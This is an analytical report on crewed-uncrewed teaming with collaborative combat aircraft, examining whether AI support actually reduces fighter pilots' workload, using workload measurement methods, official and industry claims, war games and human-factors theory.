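# Manned-unmanned teaming and aircrew workload: does AI support free pilots for complex planning?

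## What teaming asks of a pilot, and how workload is measured

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), the crew of a piloted aircraft directs one or more uncrewed aircraft during a shared mission. Many air forces now call it crewed-uncrewed teaming. Armies started with helicopters. The crew of an AH-64 Apache, the US Army's attack helicopter, can watch video from a drone flying ahead and steer it from the cockpit. Air forces are now extending the idea to fast jets. The US version is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), a semi-autonomous jet drone that flies with crewed fighters. Other countries tend to call this kind of drone a loyal or autonomous wingman. JAPCC, a NATO air power centre, lists drone roles including remote sensor, weapons carrier, decoy and radar jammer.

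Proponents also claim that software on the drones, together with AI decision aids, will lighten the crew's mental load and leave them free to plan. Critics answer that directing and checking machines is itself heavy work. Much of this disagreement depends on what a pilot has to do for a drone, which varies widely with the kind of control.

### From watching a drone's video to giving it a goal

Military planners sort teaming into five levels of interoperability (European Security & Defence, *Manned Unmanned Teaming*, 2019). At level 1, the helicopter crew receives the drone's information through its ground station. At level 2, the crew receives it directly. At level 3, the crew controls the payload, typically a camera. At level 4, they also steer the drone, and at level 5 they can launch and recover it too. Level X covers one crewed aircraft controlling several drones.

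At level 1, a ground operator flies the drone, points the camera and tells the helicopter crew what matters, while at level 4 the crew can do all of this alone. JAPCC counts this as a gain because the crew needs far less radio talk to agree on what a target is and where friendly troops are, and has fewer chances to misunderstand. But it also moves a good part of the ground operator's work into the cockpit.

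In an Apache, the job of controlling the drone goes to the copilot-gunner, who sits in front of the pilot. According to Army Times' *Army's multidomain battle brings manned unmanned teaming to the fore* (2017), at level 4 the copilot-gunner can take over the drone's sensor and weapons and set its route by waypoints, points on a map that the drone flies to in turn, while the pilot flies the helicopter. An F-22 or F-35 has one seat, so the pilot does both jobs.

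With waypoints, the pilot still has to work out how the drone should do its task. The conference paper *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* describes an alternative called task-based guidance, in which the pilot assigns a high-level task to software on board the drone. If the pilot asks for a search of a valley, for example, the software works out the route and the camera movements. The five levels do not distinguish between these two methods. Two crews can both hold level 4 control while one places every waypoint by hand and the other gives a single instruction, and their workloads may be very different.

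CCAs belong at the goal-giving end. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one in flight for the first time. The pilot gave high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A prototype, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In a separate demonstration with an older drone, the MQ-20, the F-22 pilot gave orders through a tablet in the cockpit, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

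### The jobs that come with the drone

Even a drone that accepts goals gives the pilot directing it work to do in addition to flying their own aircraft. The pilot has to decide which drone does what and within which limits, and enter these tasks while flying. The pilot then has to monitor where the drones are, how much fuel they have and whether they are doing what the pilot intended.

Reading the drones' sensor data is a separate task, and an awkward one because a drone's camera views the world from a different position than the pilot's and often on a different heading. JAPCC reports that the US Army's aeromedical laboratory warned in 2015 that a mismatch between the drone's orientation and the motion the pilot feels could add to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses the sense of the aircraft's attitude or direction. The laboratory also listed visual overload, distraction and motion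 sickness as hazards.

Some drone actions require human approval. When the U.S. Air Force announced in July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target, it stressed that humans keep oversight of weapon release. A pilot can give approval in a second, but doing so responsibly requires enough time to understand what the drone is about to shoot at.

Pilots also have to deal with failures. A data link drops, a drone misinterprets its task, or an enemy shoots one down and the pilot has to rebuild the plan around the rest. New aircraft also fail in less predictable ways. A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Hadley and Losey's *General Atomics CCA Returns to Flight* describes the six-week pause in testing that followed. Pilots can wait for a quiet moment to assign tasks, but they can't choose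 when they will have to recover from a failure.

### Where the US programmes stand

As of December 2026, the US Air Force has ordered two CCA designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. They should enter service around the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air, and pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 should follow. When it awarded the production contracts in June 2026, the Air Force set a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and roughly 1,000 eventually (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). By September it planned to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The Air Force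 is buying the software that flies the missions separately from the airframes and expects to pick its main supplier by summer 2027. That software will affect a pilot's workload more than any other component. The number of drones per pilot is also undecided, and past proposals have ranged from three to eight.

### Three claims in one

The idea that AI support frees pilots for complex planning combines three claims, and some can be true even if others are not. The claims are that the AI takes over some of the work, that the pilot's total workload falls, and that the pilot uses the freed capacity for planning and the plans improve as a result.

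In an invented sortie, a fighter pilot has twenty minutes before she reaches defended airspace, and a mobile air-defence radar is somewhere ahead. Flying alone, she spends eight minutes of attention searching for it with her own sensors, and seven on flying, radio calls and watching for threats. She uses the remaining five to work out a second route in case the radar turns up on the first.

With two drones doing the searching, she spends only one minute on it, and still spends seven on her own aircraft. She also spends two minutes telling the drones where to look, four monitoring them, three checking images in which the software has flagged a possible radar, and two dealing with a drone that has lost its data link. That leaves one of her twenty minutes, so when the software proposes a second route, she accepts it almost without reading it.

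In this example, the AI took over seven minutes of work, but the pilot's total still rose from fifteen minutes to nineteen, and her planning time shrank from five minutes to one. Minutes are a crude measure of workload, since people can do some things at once, but adding and subtracting tasks works the same way. Something similar to this rise in total workload has happened in a simulator. In *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, Durbin and Hicks (2009) had ten Apache pilots fly simulated missions with a drone. The pilots reported that the drone made finding and engaging targets less work but raised their overall workload.

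Total workload is also weak evidence about planning. If it falls, the pilot's spare time may come in ten-second intervals, too short for thinking through a route, or she may spend it watching the drones more closely. Her commanders may also notice that she has spare time and give her a third drone, which is why researchers are so interested in fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one person can supervise at once. Conversely, a good planning aid could improve the plan while leaving the pilot just as busy as before.

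### Too much work, and too little

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that current tasks take up. The rest is spare capacity. When demand nears the limit, people narrow their attention, postpone tasks or drop them. An overloaded pilot may keep flying the aircraft well but forget about a drone.

Situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, often suffers first. A pilot can see a drone's fuel figure without realising that it is low for the distance home, or realise that and still not foresee that the drone will leave in the middle of the attack. The US Army aeromedical laboratory's study, summarised by JAPCC, separated awareness of the battlefield from awareness of one's own flying, and raised the possibility that teaming improves the first but worsens the second. A single score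 for situation awareness may not show these opposing changes.

Too little work is also a problem, because operators become bored and less vigilant, and pilots who rarely practise a skill may lose it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) describe pilots as moving from hands-on flying towards supervisory control, in which a person gives goals to automated systems, monitors them and steps in when necessary. In the model they use, performance is best when demand is between underload and overload. Adaptive automation is meant to keep demand in that range by taking on tasks when the system measures or predicts overload and handing some back when the operator has too little to do.

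Teaming can produce both underload and overload in one flight. A pilot may have almost nothing to do during an hour of transit while the drones work normally, then lose the link to one and face a new threat within the same half-minute. The average workload for that flight would look comfortable despite both extremes.

### Trust, complacency and automation bias

The work of supervising drones depends partly on how much checking the pilot thinks they need. If the pilot in the invented sortie had watched her drones for one minute instead of four and skipped the image checks, her total would have dropped to thirteen minutes, less than she spent when flying alone. Whether that would have been sensible depends on how good the drones are.

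Complacency means checking automation too little because it usually works, and so missing its failures. If one of her drones had stopped searching after losing its link, a complacent pilot would have gone on believing that the area was being covered. Automation bias, a related problem, means following an aid's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Accepting the second route unread is automation bias if the route is bad and a proper look would have shown it, but if the route is good, the missed check goes unnoticed.

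The research literature recommends calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Vogl and colleagues describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Overtrust is delegating where the system is weak, and undertrust is not relying on it where it is strong. An undertrusting pilot duplicates the drone's work by checking everything it did. This complicates the claim about workload, because a low workload score can come from excellent automation or from a pilot who has stopped checking mediocre automation. Researchers can distinguish the two only in a trial where the automation sometimes fails.

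### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the pilot. With NASA-TLX, a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s, people rate six aspects of a task's load from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version, they also pick which aspect mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs, and these choices are used to weight the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average. Either way, people usually answer after the task, from memory, and a single score covers a mission that may have had a dull half-hour and a frantic minute. People also use the scale differently, so one pilot may give a 60 to a workload that another would rate 45. Comparing the same pilot's ratings with and without the drone partly avoids this problem.

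The Bedford scale, which British test pilots helped to develop, is a more direct measure of spare capacity. The pilot answers a short series of questions (could you complete the task? was the workload tolerable? was it satisfactory without reduction?) that lead to a rating from 1 to 10. A rating of 3 means the pilot had enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks. At 5 the pilot can no longer give additional tasks the attention they deserve, at 6 there is little capacity left for them, and at 10 the pilot has to abandon the task.

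The official requirement for the upgraded Apache, as Durbin and Hicks quote it, set the highest acceptable workload at a Bedford rating of 6, with 5 as the goal. That limit is reasonable for safe operation but a poor standard for judging whether pilots are free for complex planning, because a crew could meet it with almost no attention to spare beyond its current tasks.

Pilots may also rate their workload too low, because few like to admit that they were struggling, and someone who has dropped a task may not remember the strain. Durbin and Hicks therefore had experts rate the crews' workload independently, fitted the copilot-gunner with an eye tracker and recorded every button press. Observers can see what a crew does, but they have to guess how hard it was.

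A second-task test tries to measure spare capacity without relying on anyone's opinion. The pilot flies the mission while doing a small side task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up more attention. The method assumes that the pilot puts the main task first and gives the side task whatever attention is left, but people don't reliably do this. The side task also adds to the pilot's load, which makes it hard to justify in a real aircraft. Finally, the test detects only load on the kind of attention that the side task uses. Multiple resource theory, which Vogl and colleagues use, treats attention as several partly separate pools, so two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a spoken one. A light on the panel competes with a drone's video much more than a radio call does, so a test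 built on radio calls could miss the load that the video imposes.

Body signals have the advantage that they can be measured continuously. Mental effort tends to make the interval between heartbeats less variable, widen the pupils and change the balance of frequencies in the brain's electrical activity. But heat, fear and hard turns also affect the heart, light affects the pupils far more than thought does, and movement disturbs brain recordings. Eye trackers also record where a pilot looks and for how long, although a person can stare at a display without taking it in. Vogl and colleagues describe real-time body signals as noisy, individual and dependent on context, and report that models built on them often work poorly for other people or in other settings. They recorded heart and eye signals in their own experiment but did not use them to control the automation, because turning them into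 usable commands is not yet feasible. Instead, they used a computer model with a workload score for each of the 192 possible combinations of the experiment's tasks.

These instruments often disagree, and not always because of error. When a task gets harder, a pilot can maintain performance through extra effort, so workload ratings rise while results hold steady until the pilot can't sustain the effort. A pilot who gives up on a task feels relief, so workload ratings fall as results get worse. A drone can also give a crew better information that takes more effort to use. The Apache pilots in Durbin and Hicks reported more work overall, yet the drone's sensor shortened the time they took to engage targets, so judging the drone by either measure alone would have been misleading.

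None of these instruments measures the quality of a plan. A Bedford rating of 2 or a fast response to a light indicates that the pilot had spare mental capacity. To find out whether planning improved, researchers have to check how many threats a route avoids, whether it leaves enough fuel for a change of target, how it compares with what the same pilots plan unaided, and how well it holds up when the situation changes.

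## What officials, manufacturers and pilots say about workload

In April 2017 Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22 and the F-35, announced the results of a two-week demonstration called Have Raider II. An experimental F-16 had acted as a combat drone at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flying ground-attack missions while threats changed. Lockheed Martin (2017) said that effective teaming reduces the crew's high mental workload and lets them focus on "creative and complex planning and management". Proponents have made similar claims since.

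The demonstration had three objectives. The F-16 had to plan and carry out a strike by itself, based on mission priorities and available assets. It had to react to new threats and deal with equipment failures, route deviations and lost communications. Its software also had to meet an Air Force standard that allows components from different suppliers to work together. Lockheed reported success on all three, but none involved measuring workload, so the remark about planning stated what the company expected from teaming. Lockheed Martin's *Unmanned Military Case Study* lists four required tasks for the Have Raider experiments, all for the drone to perform, and repeats the remark word for word. *Lockheed, USAF demo manned/unmanned teaming*, from the trade outlet Shephard Media, was more careful, saying that teaming "is being investigated" as a way to lower workload.

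The software did the planning in this demonstration and replanned when the threats changed. If that works in combat, the pilot is left with broader planning, such as deciding which targets matter or how several aircraft should share them. Lockheed did not say which kind of planning it meant.

### The Air Force's case for simpler autonomy

In 2022 the Air Force asked its Scientific Advisory Board, which gives it independent technical advice, to study how CCAs should work with piloted aircraft. The service started from the premise that "acceptable pilot workload" would require semi-autonomous drones, Defense Daily reported. The board was to compare ways of dividing jobs, such as assigning weapons to targets, between the pilot and AI.

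That comparison would be very useful evidence on whether AI takes over work, but the public has only a short abstract. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (2023) refers readers to the board's offices for the recommendations. The terms for a 2024 follow-up, the board's *Science & Technology Review*, repeat the premise about workload in almost the same words.

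In January 2025, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said tests and simulations had shown that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought, and with less sophisticated software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, he described this software as simple algorithms with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in" and said pilot workload had fallen enough for pilots to use the drones very effectively.

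Kunkel didn't say what workload had fallen from. Since he was talking about software, he probably meant that pilots with drones are less busy than the Air Force had feared, or than they were with earlier controls. If so, their workload could have dropped from unmanageable to tolerable and still be higher than it would be without drones. He may instead have meant that they are less busy than pilots without drones. Outsiders can't check, because Kunkel gave no workload scores and even the number of drones is classified.

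He was also excited about a different use for the spare capacity, in which pilots would direct larger formations and present an enemy with more problems at once. His job was to shape the future fleet, and the Air Force wants CCAs largely because they are a cheap way to get more aircraft into the air.

The U.S. Air Force's 2026 briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes the drones as "battle managed" in teams instead of "flown". Under this supervisory control, pilots do not have to steer the drones, which saves work compared with older remotely piloted aircraft. It does not save work compared with flying a fighter alone, because that pilot had no drones to steer.

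### Where the ratios come from

Published ratios run from three to eight drones per fighter, and few began as estimates of what a pilot can handle. Frank Kendall, who made CCAs a priority as Air Force Secretary from 2021 to 2025, started with a lower ratio. In March 2023 he proposed planning for 1,000 drones, assuming two for each of 300 F-35s and 200 future fighters, to work out things like training ranges and maintenance. He called the number "somewhat arbitrary", Janes reported, and said the eventual ratio would depend partly on what the technology could support.

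The range of three to five also comes from Kendall. In September 2024 he told reporters that he had started with that range and that the Air Force was now discussing bigger numbers (Rosenberg (2024), in *AFA 2024*). Defense Daily's *USAF Examining ‘Trade Space’ for Number of CCAs* describes five as his high-end planning number, while programme officers were still examining a range of options. None of these reports ties these numbers to a particular test.

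The figure of six or seven comes from Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank. In *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022), she credits it to unnamed "industry studies" and uses it to show how far drones could enlarge a formation. She also warns that the workload has to be manageable. By 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine was citing six or seven as a Mitchell Institute recommendation, which made the figure sound firmer than it was.

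In September 2024 John Clark, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works division, showed reporters a control station meant to help pilots effectively direct "four to eight CCAs" while flying their own aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. In January 2025 Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors that an F-35 could already control up to eight, and that the company had shown this to the Air Force Secretary a few months earlier.

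The flight tests that Lockheed described at the time were much smaller. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), a "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. It was the third test of its type and the first in which a human directed the AI in real time. The battle manager sat in the back seat, so was probably not also flying the L-39. For the F-35, Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* describes controlling one drone in flight, using hardware and software architectures built for future F-35 tests. When an F-22 pilot first directed a CCA, in October 2026, the pilot also controlled only one.

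Taiclet may well be right that a data link and a tablet can send commands to eight aircraft, but it is unclear how many of them a pilot can keep track of in a fight. Lockheed also had money at stake. It had lost the first round of the CCA competition and planned to bid in the second, and Taiclet told investors that the company could sell both the drones and the fighters that control them.

### Cropsey's warning about data

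Nearly two years after Kunkel's optimistic account, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's top acquisition office, gave a much gloomier one at the training and simulation conference I/ITSEC on 1 December 2026. Speaking about military operators generally, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming them in real time. Turning to CCAs, he said that if the Air Force wasn't careful, it risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything (Trevithick).

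Cropsey sees a difficulty in having the system collect data from every available sensor, try to make sense of it and pass the result to the person who has to decide where to point and what to shoot. In his view, the designers haven't finished until that decision is largely intuitive in combat. He compared the goal to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use.

Cropsey and Kunkel could both be right, because they were talking about different parts of the job. Kunkel's simpler autonomy makes it easier to tell drones what to do, while Cropsey is mostly concerned with the information that comes back. A pilot could command six drones with a single tap and then receive six sets of sensor data, along with data from the rest of the force. The Apache crews in Durbin and Hicks's simulator had a similar problem with one drone, which helped them find targets but increased their overall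 workload.

Cropsey gave no measurements either. His warning has some credibility because his office buys these aircraft, so he gains little by publicizing an unsolved problem with them. But he was asking for better tools and praising virtual trials at a conference for the industry that sells simulators.

Even if the Air Force solves the data problem, pilots may not gain time for complex planning, because Cropsey's priority is speed. He wants operators to make faster and more lethal decisions, and to get from observing to acting much faster than the enemy does. A pilot who is too busy making ten simple decisions a minute to plan anything complex might still perform very well by that standard.

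### Kendall's argument for leaving more to the AI

Another way to reduce a pilot's workload is to let AI make decisions without asking the pilot. Kendall argued for this at a Mitchell Institute event on 16 July 2026, eighteen months after leaving office. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it", though he added that "you got to be confident of that". He gave the example of a rifleman on a shooting range who has to decide which pop-up targets to fire at. He argued that it was easy to imagine AI being perfect at this, whereas people get tired and afraid (Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*).

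As Secretary, Kendall had been more restrictive about armed drones. In September 2024 he wanted them under "tight control" through secure line-of-sight links, and expected a drone that lost communications to return home by default, according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the later one depends on AI passing a test it had not yet passed. But they affect workload very differently. Under tight control, the pilot has to understand each engagement well enough to approve it. If the AI decides, the pilot no longer has to do that work but also loses the chance to catch a mistake.

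Kendall's conditions would move some of the work to before the flight. The Air Force would have to verify that the AI follows its rules and give operators a lot of practice with it. He also suggested using simulations to examine how operators use the tools and whether their interventions are necessary. These simulations could be a good way to study calibrated trust, since they would show which pilots interfere with the AI's sound decisions and which let bad ones through.

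Part of Kendall's confidence came from an hour he spent in May 2024 in the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under AI control. It flew against a crewed F-16 whose pilot had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience, and Kendall judged the contest roughly even (Defense One (2024)). The two aircraft were manoeuvring against each other, and nobody was directing a formation of drones. Skill at getting into a firing position is also weak evidence of judgement in choosing targets.

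Kendall had more relevant evidence from simulators, where pilots sit in cockpits, see simulated friends and threats on their sensors and fight a battle together (C4ISRNET). He said pilots with CCAs were "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters (Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026)). If so, the drones are very valuable in combat, but they may not reduce workload. The side with drones has more aircraft to absorb the enemy's attention, so it could win easily even if its pilots were working much harder. Kendall gave no workload figures and did not say how many drones each pilot had.

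Kendall also recalled asking officers who were developing CCA tactics why there wasn't more resistance to the drones. A young fighter pilot answered that the drones were going to save pilots' lives. Pilots who believe this have good reason to want the drones whether or not they reduce workload, so pilots' enthusiasm is poor evidence of a lighter workload.

Kendall has a personal stake in the debate. He launched the CCA programme as Secretary and had earlier worked in the defence industry. In July 2026 he had just published a book on the subject, *Lethal Autonomy*, which prompted the event (Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026)).

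### What pilots wanted from the drones

In 2022, some fighter pilots were less enthusiastic than the one Kendall quoted. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, complained that engineers had concentrated on removing people from the drones' control systems and neglected how pilots would work with the drones. An unnamed Air Force operator told her that the demonstrations were great, but that the drones were "not much farther along than PowerPoint" as something to go to war with. The president of a company developing autonomous aircraft said that operators didn't trust the systems. These remarks are too few to show how many pilots had doubts.

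Penney's analysis of workload starts with how a flight lead, the pilot in charge of a small formation, commands human wingmen. With a new wingman, the lead uses what Penney calls directive control, giving exact orders such as when to turn and how hard. This is tiring because the lead has to keep imagining the view from the other cockpit and more or less fly the mission for the wingman. With a trusted wingman, the lead can use descriptive control, stating the goal and letting the wingman choose the method. For instance, a lead who is busy with one engagement might send the wingman to investigate a possible new threat alone.

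Descriptive control saves the most work, so proponents of CCAs favour it. But Penney points out that machine-learning software can fail badly in situations unlike those it trained on, so a drone may need detailed orders when something confusing and unexpected happens. Pilots are also busiest then and most need to hand work over, so drones that save effort during the easy part of a mission could add work when pilots are least able to take it on.

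Her solution is to let pilots switch between the two kinds of control during a mission. She also wants drones to communicate as a good wingman does, by suggesting a better course of action or replying "unable" with a short explanation. If the data link fails, the drones should follow a plan agreed in advance. Pilots should also be able to check which sensor supplied each piece of information in the combined picture on their displays. F-22 and F-35 pilots already do this occasionally, and discard data they think is misleading.

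Some of these features would reduce work, especially the agreed plan for a lost link. Others would add to it, because somebody has to read and judge the drone's suggestions. Penney accepts that pilots must monitor the drones' understanding of the battle and step in when the software cannot handle the situation. She hopes that good design will make these interactions take little enough attention that pilots can focus on interpreting the situation, making decisions and carrying out tactics. Her chapter on workload supports this with cockpit history and design advice but contains no measurements.

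Penney worked in the defence industry before joining the Mitchell Institute, which is affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association and exists partly to promote the advantages of air power. The institute's policy is not to advocate particular companies or their products. Penney criticises the programme but wants it to succeed, and her report supports buying CCAs in large numbers.

### War games with hundreds of drones and no cockpits

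The institute also ran a series of war games. In July 2023 it brought together experienced operators, technologists and engineers from the Air Force and the defence industry to plan an air campaign in defence of Taiwan. Three "blue" teams played the US side, a "red" team played the Chinese forces and a "white" team awarded points, European Security & Defence reported. The blue teams chose from ten imaginary CCA designs from an earlier workshop and proposed ways to use them with existing fighters and bombers.

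The teams mostly wanted large numbers of cheap drones. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) reports that they requested 562 for the first two days of fighting, of which 402 were a single expendable type. They used these as decoys and jammers, to make the Chinese air defences reveal themselves and waste missiles. For the following two weeks they shifted towards more capable drones that could carry more weapons and return for another mission. No team asked for the two most expensive designs, which could fly at supersonic speed and turn like a fighter, because at that price they would rather have had more F-35s.

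These choices show what planners want a drone to do, but almost nothing about workload, since nobody had to direct any of the 562 drones while flying an aircraft. The Mitchell Institute (2024) set up the series to refine requirements, develop operating concepts and understand logistics, not to measure workload. In a third exercise, in July 2024, more than sixty participants worked on logistics. But a game without cockpits makes large numbers of drones look easier to use than they may be, because players have to account for the money and bases the drones require but not the attention needed to direct them.

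The players suggested that CCAs should sometimes fight alongside other drones instead of always supporting a crewed aircraft. Gunzinger and colleagues caution that this would require more capable and more expensive autonomy. Kunkel's simple algorithms might not be enough.

Many participants had a stake in the result. The Air Force players belonged to a service seeking money for CCAs, and the industry players worked in the sector that would build them. Gunzinger, a bomber pilot, and Stutzriem, a fighter pilot, are retired Air Force officers. Sweetman, an aviation journalist, had worked for the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman and then founded a consultancy. Executives from the drone makers Kratos and General Atomics took part in the discussion when the Mitchell Institute launched the report. The experts' unanimous view that CCAs would not reduce the number of fighters the Air Force needs suited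 nearly everyone involved.

### Tablets, helmets and advice in the cockpit

Manufacturers present better interfaces as the main remedy for overload, and there is some precedent for this. When McDonnell engineers designed the F-4 fighter, they worried that one person could not fly it, work its powerful radar and fire its missiles at once, so they added a second cockpit. Its successor, the F-15, needed only one pilot, which Penney attributes to better processing and human factors engineering, the study of how to fit machines to the people who use them. But the F-15 pilot managed the sensors of only one aircraft and did not have to supervise several others.

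For CCAs, the first interface has been a touchscreen tablet. Lockheed says an F-22 or F-35 pilot can use one to direct several drones to engage enemies. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, said in a 2024 podcast that when he flew in a jet with a tablet, it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons while also thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do next. His company makes CCAs and has shown its own tablet-based control system, so this is a frank admission, but it is also one person's impression of one flight. Clark, at Lockheed, said tablets were possibly the fastest way to begin experiments but perhaps not the final solution (TWZ).

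Penney objects to strapping a tablet into the cockpit because pilots have to look away from their other displays to use it. She says engineers developing the Sidewinder missile wanted a gauge to show when it had detected its target. Glenn Tierney, a test pilot, refused to take his eyes off the enemy to read it, so they used a sound instead, which pilots still listen for. Penney wants drone controls built into the fighter's own software, using switches and symbols that pilots already know. That would make orders easier to give, but pilots would still have the work of deciding what to order.

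In July 2026 BAE Systems, a British defence company, unveiled Project Intuity, a prototype helmet display meant to spare pilots from looking down. It projects information onto the visor and combines head tracking with sounds that seem to come from a particular direction. BAE says the system will filter the data and show pilots what is most important. According to *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026), the visor has twice the display area of current helmets. A larger display could just as easily carry more information as make the same amount easier to read, and BAE published no results on how busy pilots were when they used it. The company expects pilots to have more data to process than ever before, and expects this to create demand for its helmets.

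Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker whose parent company RTX supplies autonomy software for CCAs, went further by using software to advise the pilot. In 2022 it let a journalist command six drones from a mock cockpit in an exhibition hall. When one drone's jammer failed, Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot working for Collins, used the touchscreen to put that drone in a holding pattern and give its job to another. A second drone then lost the use of its weapons, two more were shot down, and a cyberattack disabled the weapons on the journalist's own aircraft. Throughout, the software estimated the chances of success and survival and recommended what to do (Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*).

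Of these products, the Collins software comes closest to helping with planning itself. Hurst said that a pilot in a hurry could accept a recommendation with a single command, but warned that no system is perfect and "you're always going to have to mentally back up what that is". He still expected the software to reduce workload, and it might, since checking a good proposal is often quicker than devising one. But the exhibition couldn't test that, because the journalist had no aircraft to fly and a former fighter pilot did much of the work for him.

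## Theory and computer models of how many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers have tried to derive the number of drones one pilot can supervise from how long each task takes and how well people can combine tasks, rather than from planning figures or company statements. Some use a one-line formula, while others simulate a whole mission on a computer. Both approaches draw on older work about attention and automation, most of which was not about drones.

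### Why some tasks clash

The American psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed multiple resource theory, which holds that people have partly separate pools of attention. He used it to explain the results of more than 50 studies in which people did two things at once. People coped better when the two tasks used different mental structures, and sometimes making one task harder did not worsen performance on the other. The theory also helps explain why drivers find it much easier to listen to directions than to read them. Earlier theories tended to treat attention as a bottleneck that lets through one task at a time, or as a single pool of mental effort that all tasks share, and neither idea accounts for this difference.

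*Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (Wickens, 2008) describes four divisions of mental resources. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from acting. Spatial tasks, such as judging where a drone is, use different resources from verbal ones. Hearing and sight use partly separate resources. Within sight, focal vision, which people use to read text and recognise symbols, is partly separate from ambient vision, which they use to sense orientation and movement.

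A drone's video and the fighter's own radar display both need focal vision and spatial thinking, so a pilot will struggle to follow both at once. A spoken message from the drone would reduce that conflict but compete with the radio. Designers can use the theory to choose between a voice, a tone and a symbol. Researchers in Munich have built it into an assistant for helicopter crews.

Wickens also gives a simple way to score how much two tasks interfere with each other. Each task gets 0 if it is automatic for the person, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four divisions on which both tasks need the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8. If a pilot studying a drone's video (difficult) has to read its fuel figure from a screen (easy), the pair scores three points for difficulty and three for overlap, because both tasks use perception,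 sight and focal vision. If a voice reads out the fuel figure instead, the tasks overlap only in perception, and the score falls from 6 to 4.

In a driving simulator, a version of this formula accounted for 98% of the differences between conditions in how drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the differences in how they performed a second task in the car. It did not predict how well they kept in lane, partly because drivers treated lane-keeping as their main job and protected it, and partly because ambient vision let them hold the lane while glancing down. Pilots will presumably protect the flying of their own aircraft in the same way, leaving only their remaining attention for the drones.

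The theory is less useful for questions about planning. Wickens points out that it matters mainly once people are overloaded, when it helps predict how much their performance will suffer, and that it adds little while they still have spare capacity. He designed the model to compare cockpits or sets of tasks, and warns against using it to judge whether a level of performance is acceptable.

### The work that automation leaves behind

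Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Automation can make the hard parts of the job harder by removing the easy parts. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, and people still cite it in debates about automation.

Taking over is difficult partly because skills fade when people don't use them. A plant operator who used to adjust a process smoothly may overshoot after months of watching a computer do it. Operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the state of the process.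 A fighter pilot whose drone suddenly needs help in a battle doesn't have that time.

Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice if they stop working. A pilot supervising drones is less likely to be bored than a plant operator, because the pilot also has an aircraft to fly. The greater danger is that flying and fighting will leave too little time to monitor the drones.

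Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions applies even more directly to AI planning aids. If engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person cannot check each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. To allow a detailed check, the computer would have to work at a pace and by methods the person can follow, even if these are less efficient. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

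She based her argument on other people's studies and did not claim that automation always adds work. She recommended simulator practice, good alarms and systems that fail in obvious ways. But these remedies also take effort, and she thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because operators would hardly ever practise on the real system.

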